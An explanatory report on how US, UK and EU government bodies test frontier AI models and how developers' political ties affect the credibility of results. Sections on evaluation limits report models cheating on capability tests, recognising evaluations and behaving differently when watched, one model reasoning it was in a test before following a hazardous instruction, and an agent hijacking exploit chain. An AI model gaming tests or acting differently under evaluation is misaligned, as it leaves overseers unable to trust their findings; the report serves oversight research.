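# Keeping government testing of frontier AI models credible when developers have political ties

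## How governments test frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These models write software, answer research questions and, when a developer connects them to a computer, work through long tasks as "agents" with little supervision. Some of these abilities would also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous virus, so several governments have set up technical teams since 2023 to examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. Such a team is called a state evaluator, as distinct from a private auditor or the developer's own testers. Testing a model before the public can use it is called pre-deployment evaluation.

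This testing has become politically delicate because some companies submitting models are close to the government in power and others are in open dispute with it. Outsiders' trust in a test result should depend partly on how the test works and partly on who runs it and under what rules.

Testers of frontier AI models are in a weaker position than car safety regulators. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyzes the data, shares them with the public and sets national standards, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AI testers cannot buy an unreleased model as they could a car, so the developer has to provide it. There is no agreed standard for passing or failing, and publishing the results is often optional.

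### The steps of an evaluation

Testers can have several levels of access to a model. The most limited is the public interface, which any customer can use. A poor answer there may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that safeguards kept it from answering. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. To tell which explanation is right, testers ask for a version with these safeguards reduced or removed. The US testing agreements of May 2026 allow for this, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. A developer may also share internal documents, such as the design of its filters or the results of its own tests, which help a small team focus on likely weaknesses.

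Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download such an "open-weight" model and run it on their own hardware, so a government evaluator can test it without the developer's consent.

Once access is settled, the evaluator measures what the model can do. A typical cybersecurity test gives the model a deliberately flawed computer system and checks whether it finds a hidden string of text that only an intruder could reach. In biology, testers ask the model for help with laboratory problems that normally take specialist training. They may also run an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and a comparable group attempts it without. The difference in success between the groups estimates what the model adds. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking comments until February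 22, 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

A model's score depends heavily on the tester's choices, even when the tester is honest. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a practice system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10 percent on tasks of this difficulty. A tester who allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will report about 65 percent for the same model, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

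A benchmark score also depends on chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. If a model solves 60 percent of 200 tasks, and evaluators treat those tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 67 percent. Someone who cares only about those 200 tasks can ignore this source of error. For reasons like these, NIST has argued that evaluations become more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing their results.

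The model being tested can also distort test results, even when the tester is competent and has no political motive. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported cheating in its evaluations of frontier models, and its American counterpart has written about the same problem. Cheating here means passing a test in a way its designers did not intend, such as looking up the solution, and it makes a model seem more capable than it is. The opposite error is also possible, because recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. Rost (2026) notes this in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six systems of AI oversight, and adds that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not resolve it.

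Capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker who faced no safeguards. Evaluators then restore the safeguards and try to defeat them, known as red-teaming, to learn how much skill and time an attacker would need. One common method is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described red-teaming its safeguards against biological misuse jointly with the American and British testers, along with end-to-end security tests of its products. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the think tank CEPA.

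The evaluator then reports to the developer, who can repair the faults before an attacker finds them. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute says this work is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help the leading developers strengthen their systems. Companies that agree to be inspected therefore also get free security advice, which partly explains why they volunteer.

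In the US, OpenAI's work with NIST on an agent that operates a computer on a user's behalf uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were "useless" to an attacker because of existing security measures. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique that corrupts the context data an agent works from. OpenAI said a sophisticated attacker could have used the combination to remotely control the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

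This is good evidence that a state evaluator can find flaws that a well-funded company has missed and misjudged. It is weaker evidence about how the evaluator behaves when its findings are unwelcome, because the account comes from OpenAI, which chose to describe successful cooperation.

Publishing the results is the last step in testing, and it does not always happen. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across two years of testing. The institute has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint British and American assessment found that another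 Chinese model, Kimi K3, trails the leading US closed models on cyber capability.

In the US, the single-model assessments that NIST lists from 2026 are also of Chinese systems, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The list also includes an older pre-deployment evaluation conducted jointly by the American and British institutes. The US government thus publishes a good deal about foreign competitors' models, but rather less about the domestic models its testers see before release.

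### The American, British and European bodies

The US testing center has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, filed under *AI Safety Institute*, the department called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

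On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "Artificial Intelligence", a campaign that Hendrix (2026) traces in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. The order led to the center's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

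The executive branch created the center and twice renamed it without an act of Congress. The center's testing of American models depends on the developers' consent. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversary countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors.

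Other duties listed on the same page are closer to trade promotion. The center is the industry's main point of contact in the government, and it is meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to figures from ABC News. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

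Five developers had testing agreements with the center by May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed the first two in August 2024. The center later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These cover evaluation before and after public release, as well as joint research. The center said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026).

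Britain's institute has been more stable. The government founded it in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and in 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. It is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, so it too answers to ministers. It has access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. They say its main weakness is that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill.

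That goodwill does not depend entirely on the developers. The Trump administration had asked American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The US government has no formal role in British testing, but for a time it was in a position to cut off the supply of models.

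The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. Its authority comes from the EU's AI Act, a binding regulation that lets the Commission require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Developers who sell in Europe cannot simply decline, whereas taking part in US and UK government testing is formally voluntary.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which added another route into government testing, run mainly by security agencies. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump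 Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as framing AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. Much of the order so deals with defending computer networks, and only one section covers testing frontier models.

Under that section, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to produce two things, one of which was a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a set threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The Commerce Department has a consulting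 role in the design through the director of NIST, but the text does not name the testing center.

The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model with alarming skill in biology but modest skill in cyber operations would not qualify as covered, and testing it would be left to the Commerce Department's voluntary, unclassified program. As with any cutoff, a model whose true ability is close to the threshold can land on either side by luck or because of how many attempts the tester allows.

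The agencies' other task was to create a voluntary framework for developers, which would work roughly as follows. While a model is still under development, a company asks the government whether the model meets the definition of a covered frontier model. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government jointly select these partners, which receive the model early. The company chooses when to release the model to the public.

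The review can last at most 30 days but has no minimum length, so a two-day review would also fit the text. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Confidentiality rules protect the developer's intellectual property throughout.

Giving defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws makes sense because they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Anthropic had already done this voluntarily in April 2026, when it limited the first use of its Mythos model to defensive security work at selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, UPI reported. The order extends early access to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks. Being a partner is therefore valuable for security and, for technology companies, for business. The order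 sets no criteria for choosing among applicants beyond the general aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening cybersecurity.

The president included a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but another clause preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. Under a third clause, standard in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer who suspects that the NSA has treated its model more harshly than a rival's cannot sue on the basis of the order. The White House finalized the framework at the start of August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but it has not released the details.

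A developer's political ties raise a question about results produced in this way because the officials involved have wide discretion and outsiders can see little of how they use it. For example, the NSA might place a model from a company whose owners gave heavily to the president's campaign just below the threshold, and a model of similar ability from a company that is suing his administration just above it. Both findings may be correct, but the first company may instead have received a favor, or the second a punishment. A reader who cannot see the benchmark, the scores or the reasons cannot tell which happened.

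## What makes a government test result credible

A test result is credible to the extent that it should change the beliefs of an outsider who knows the tester's incentives. Public belief can differ from this, because people may accept a worthless result that an official announced confidently, or reject a sound one because they dislike the government.

### Accuracy, independence and appearance

A test result can be accurate and still give people no reason to believe it. Suppose that one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and that an official who wants to please the industry clears every model without testing it. The official will be right 90 percent of the time, but outsiders learn nothing about a model from its clearance, because the official would have cleared a dangerous model too.

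Auditors have long distinguished between two kinds of independence, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines in its standards for government auditing. Independence of mind, which other auditors call independence in fact, means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's professional judgment. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a "reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the auditor's judgment was compromised. This third party is an imaginary person with relevant skills who weighs all the facts, including any safeguards, so a suspicious headline alone doesn't show that an auditor lacks independence in appearance.

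Appearance matters because outsiders cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind. The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires company auditors to be independent "in fact and in appearance" because investors who doubt an auditor's independence will trust the audit less. Munter (2022), writing from the SEC chief accountant's office, warned that an auditor who avoids every relationship on the prohibited list may still fail this general standard.

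In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI testers. According to Bak-Coleman, the rules' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), by contrast, lists job negotiations with the audited body as a threat to independence. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address a tester's hope of being invited back.

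That hope can influence even highly skilled testers. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Government testers in the US and Britain also rely on voluntary access. Testers who depend on such access may have a reason to describe a serious flaw gently.

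Other testers are independent but lack the means to find much. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 recalls a "small, excellent team" that lacked both the funding and the access its work required. Time is often short as well. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time are more likely to miss dangerous abilities because they have less chance to debug their tests, repeat them and design new ones for the model.

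Finally, a tester can be honest and competent and still not be believed. If outsiders ignore good evidence of its honesty, the result is still credible and they are mistaken, but if they cannot tell it from a dishonest tester, their doubt is reasonable. The US center risks being doubted for this second reason. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. This leaves outsiders to judge the center mostly by guessing at motives, though neither fact shows that anyone has altered a finding.

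### How suspected bias changes the weight of a result

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a suspicion of bias should matter. For a clean result, meaning that the tester reports no danger, the rule is:

P(dangerous | clean) = P(clean | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(clean)

In an invented example, 10 percent of models are dangerous, and an honest tester flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tester flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones. It clears the other 865, of which 10 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. Of the 135 models it flags, 90 are dangerous, so an adverse finding raises the probability to 67 percent.

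Suppose the developer has friends in government, and an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance the tester will clear this developer whatever it finds. A dangerous model then gets a clean result with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and a safe one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965. After a clean result, the probability of danger is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.8685), or 4.1 percent, more than three times as high as it would be without the political ties. An adverse finding still raises the probability of danger to 67 percent, because a tester that was going to clear the developer regardless would not have issued one.

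If the government instead dislikes the developer, adverse findings become less credible. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the tester flags the model regardless of the evidence. A dangerous model is then flagged with probability 0.93 and a safe one with probability 0.335. An adverse finding raises the probability of danger only to 24 percent, while a clean result still lowers it to 1.2 percent.

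| What the outsider believes about the tester | Probability of danger after a clean result | Probability of danger after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and able | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% chance that it clears the developer regardless | 4.1% | 67% |
| 30% chance that it flags the developer regardless | 1.2% | 24% |
| 15% chance of each | 2.9% | 32% |
| Honest, but catches only 40% of dangerous models | 6.6% | 47% |

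A clearance is less credible when the tester favors the developer, and a warning is less credible when the tester is hostile to it. A reader who knows which way a tester leans can still learn a lot from findings that go against that leaning. If the NSA flagged a model from one of the president's donors, the finding would deserve nearly full weight, and so would a clean result for a company that was suing his administration. A reader who suspects bias but doesn't know its direction has to discount both clearances and warnings.

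Bias against a developer is a safety problem as well as unfair to the company. If a model from a developer the government dislikes is dangerous, many people will reasonably treat the government's warning as a political attack, and some will keep using the model.

The last row of the table shows that skill can matter more than independence. A clean result from the honest but weak tester leaves more doubt than one from an able tester with a 30 percent chance of doing the developer a favor. This comparison depends on the invented numbers, though. Research on other industries finds that political ties bias regulators, but nobody has measured the effect in AI testing. The pressure to clear a model may also be strongest when the finding is most serious, which would make the able but biased tester's clearances less reliable than the table suggests.

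### AI Assurance Levels

An outsider also needs to know how much the tester had to take on trust from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. The scale is meant for private audits of whole companies, but it can also describe government tests.

| Level | Access and time | What the auditor still takes on trust |
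|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Most of the company's statements about itself, and that it is concealing nothing |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, plus test logs, decision records and staff interviews, for months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
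| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision, for several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, with unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or knows of a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but could not rule out a second, undisclosed system. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a sophisticated fraud could still succeed.

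Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. A review under Executive Order 14409, which lasts at most 30 days, would probably rank near AAL-1, although the government has not released enough detail to be sure.

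Even a correct audit finding can mislead if it covers too little. A company may have one well-protected public model and several riskier versions for its own staff or particular customers. If an auditor examines only the public model, readers may take the result as a verdict on the whole company, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness."

The scale's main weakness for government testing is that it mostly ranks trust in the developer, while readers of a government result also have to trust the government. A tester with complete access to a company could still suppress its findings to please a minister. Only the upper levels include safeguards against this. At AAL-3, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, and at AAL-4, several independently selected teams check the company without relying on one another.

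### Who has to believe the result

How much proof a result needs depends on who has to believe it. Most members of the public will never read a technical report, so they depend on journalists, academics and other critics to check it. A result is credible to the public only if the tester releases enough information for those critics to look for mistakes.

Rival developers understand the tests better and know their own results. They are likely to care most about equal treatment. A finding that one company's model can break into computer networks may be accurate, and its competitors may accept it, but the company will object if the tester gave its model ten attempts per task and a rival's model only one.

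Courts look for reasons and a record of how the agency reached its decision, and a judge cannot assess reasons that the agency withholds. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that current static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about how AI systems perform in the real world, and that AI governance should rest on ongoing evaluation with a basis in law. Some reformers also propose having one body write the standard and another apply it, which might give a court more confidence in the finding.

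Foreign governments are the hardest to convince because they may distrust both the company and the state that tested its model. Brundage and colleagues think that a very skeptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that the US and China might need it to verify an agreement on safety standards. Current testing is far from AAL-4. When the British and American institutes found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models on cyber capability, officials in London had little reason to doubt the result, but officials in Beijing could point out that both testers belong to allied governments with an interest in that conclusion.

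### Limits that independence does not remove

In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science of AI testing and the field's independence. Making testers independent would not fix the scientific problems.

A clean test result is weaker evidence than an adverse one, even when the tester is honest. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a practice network without cheating has the ability to do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or further training. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that the science was too young for a tester to certify a system as safe. The institute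 also thought it was far from eliciting everything a determined attacker could get out of a model.

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models have improved faster than the methods for evaluating them. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine cyber tests that the scores reveal little about their limits, and harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible version of one such test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Cheating also inflates scores, and UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

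The most troubling limit is that models can often recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

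A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or behave differently if it does. The evidence that suspecting a test changes behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, examined hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning was visible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence of an effect from earlier experiments, in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognizing a test and the models' safety-related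 behavior changed.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers looking for deception now need to examine models' internals, because tests that rely only on outputs are increasingly vulnerable to it. Rost is less hopeful. He thinks disclosure could fix the secrecy around a simple sentencing algorithm, whose workings any trained statistician could check, but could not fix the problem of a model gaming its own evaluation.

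UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* shows how an honest tester can report a favourable result along with its limitations. The institute placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company and found no unprompted sabotage. It also disclosed that every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and that it could not rule out that this had improved their behaviour.

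Such a caveat can matter as much as a suspicion of political bias. If half of the dangerous models in the earlier example recognized the test and behaved well until it was over, the honest tester would clear 55 of the 100 instead of 10. A clean result would then lower the probability of danger only to 6 percent.

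## Political connections between AI developers and governments

To judge whether a tester might be biased for or against a developer, an outsider needs to know about the developer's relationship with the tester's political superiors. A political connection is a tie of money, personnel, contracts or loyalty between a developer and people in government.

Researchers often define political connections more narrowly so that they can count them. In *Politically Connected Firms* (2006), Mara Faccio counted a company as connected only if a top officer or large shareholder was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or was closely related to a top official. She found that 541 of 20,202 listed companies in 47 countries, fewer than 3 percent, were connected. Her definition leaves out donations and contracts, which are among the main ties between American AI developers and their government.

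### How ties form

Donations are the easiest ties to trace. In the US, donors can give to candidates, to a new president's inaugural committee or to a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Contracts make the company and the agency depend on each other, because the company wants the revenue and an agency that has built its work around a model has a reason to avoid learning that the model is dangerous. People who move between companies and government bring friendships with them, and sometimes hope for a job later.

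Officials, their relatives or the state itself may also own part of a developer. An executive with personal access to a president or minister can bypass the testers and complain to that person about a test. Shared ideology is the hardest tie to measure, since officials who think AI regulation is mostly a nuisance may be lenient with every developer without knowing any of them.

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials about a policy, and it requires no existing relationship with them. It becomes a political connection when it builds a lasting relationship that gives officials a reason to treat one company differently from another. Corruption is the abuse of office for private gain, as when an official takes a bribe for a decision. A connection requires no such exchange, since an official may soften a finding about a donor's model without the donor asking or even knowing.

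A connection can also be hostile. A president may resent a company for funding his opponents, criticizing him in public or refusing a contract.

Executive Order 14409 leaves discretion to officials, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that companies confident of their access to the White House may prefer this to a comprehensive law. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies that wanted to become trusted partners to approach the relevant agencies "proactively".

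### Election spending by the AI industry

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and other political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, says the industry first courted the incoming Trump administration in late 2024 and saw clear policy "returns". The timing alone doesn't show that the gifts caused the policy, because Trump had already campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order.

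AI industry donors funded rival political networks. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded the largest network, Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections.

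The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI and who lost his race. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If so, some campaign spending is hidden from the public, even though it is the most visible kind of political tie.

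The spending did not reliably put allies in office. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Congress also has little day-to-day control over the American testers, who work for the executive branch. Ties to the president and his appointees are therefore more likely to affect a particular test, while ties to Congress matter more for whether testing becomes compulsory.

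### The main American developers

OpenAI has some of the closest ties to the Trump administration. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and stood beside Trump the day after the inauguration to announce Stargate, a data-center venture. Federal filings show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's large investors, is the firm of Joshua Kushner, whose brother is Trump's son-in-law. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and later agreed to supply AI for classified systems. A photograph published with Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* shows Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sitting with Trump at a G7 meeting in June 2026.

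xAI shows how quickly a tie can change direction. Its founder, Elon Musk, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then led the administration's cost-cutting effort, known as DOGE. The two men fell out publicly in June 2025, and Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies. Yet in July the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as its rivals. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, a major government contractor, now owns xAI.

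Google gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its subsidiary YouTube paid $24.5 million in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his account. Meanwhile, the Justice Department kept pursuing two antitrust cases against the company. This mix of friendly and hostile ties made it hard for an outsider to tell whether an official would favor Google or oppose it.

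Meta gave $1 million to the inaugural fund, paid $25 million to settle a similar lawsuit and set up super PACs of its own. In January 2026 it made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president and vice chairman. Microsoft's ties come more from its long history of supplying software to federal agencies. The White House also listed it among the donors to Trump's new ballroom.

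Anthropic also had friendly ties with the government at first. US intelligence and defense agencies began using its Claude models in 2024, and the company won its own Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It hired Tarun Chhabra, a national security official under Biden, and in February 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. But in October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would suit it.

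Officials and governments have also had financial ties to the AI industry. Sacks, a venture capitalist, kept many technology investments under ethics waivers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, previously worked at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has backed OpenAI and xAI and helped fund Leading the Future. Since August 2025 the US government has owned about a tenth of Intel, which makes chips rather than frontier models. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

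All five companies with testing agreements at the US center have sold AI services to the federal government. The overwhelming majority of companies in Faccio's sample were unconnected, but frontier AI has no obvious group of unconnected American developers for comparison. The important differences among these developers are how strong their ties are and whether those ties are friendly.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

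The clearest case of a hostile relationship between a developer and a government began with a contract negotiation. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI made possible. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

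On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods essential to national security. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

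The formal designations followed in letters dated March 3. The government had never before applied such a designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that a vendor could alter or disable a model during a war, and that the military would be relying on a "black box" in the hands of a hostile party. He also cited Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations, including its dealings with the press, and an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

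Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the more general case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument is serious because commanders need to know what their equipment will do. It supports choosing another supplier more clearly than it supports punishing Anthropic's customers.

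Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in one of the cases on August 27 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute in her case, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic.

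Lin based much of the ruling's reasoning on what officials had done. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On March 4, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

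A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever.

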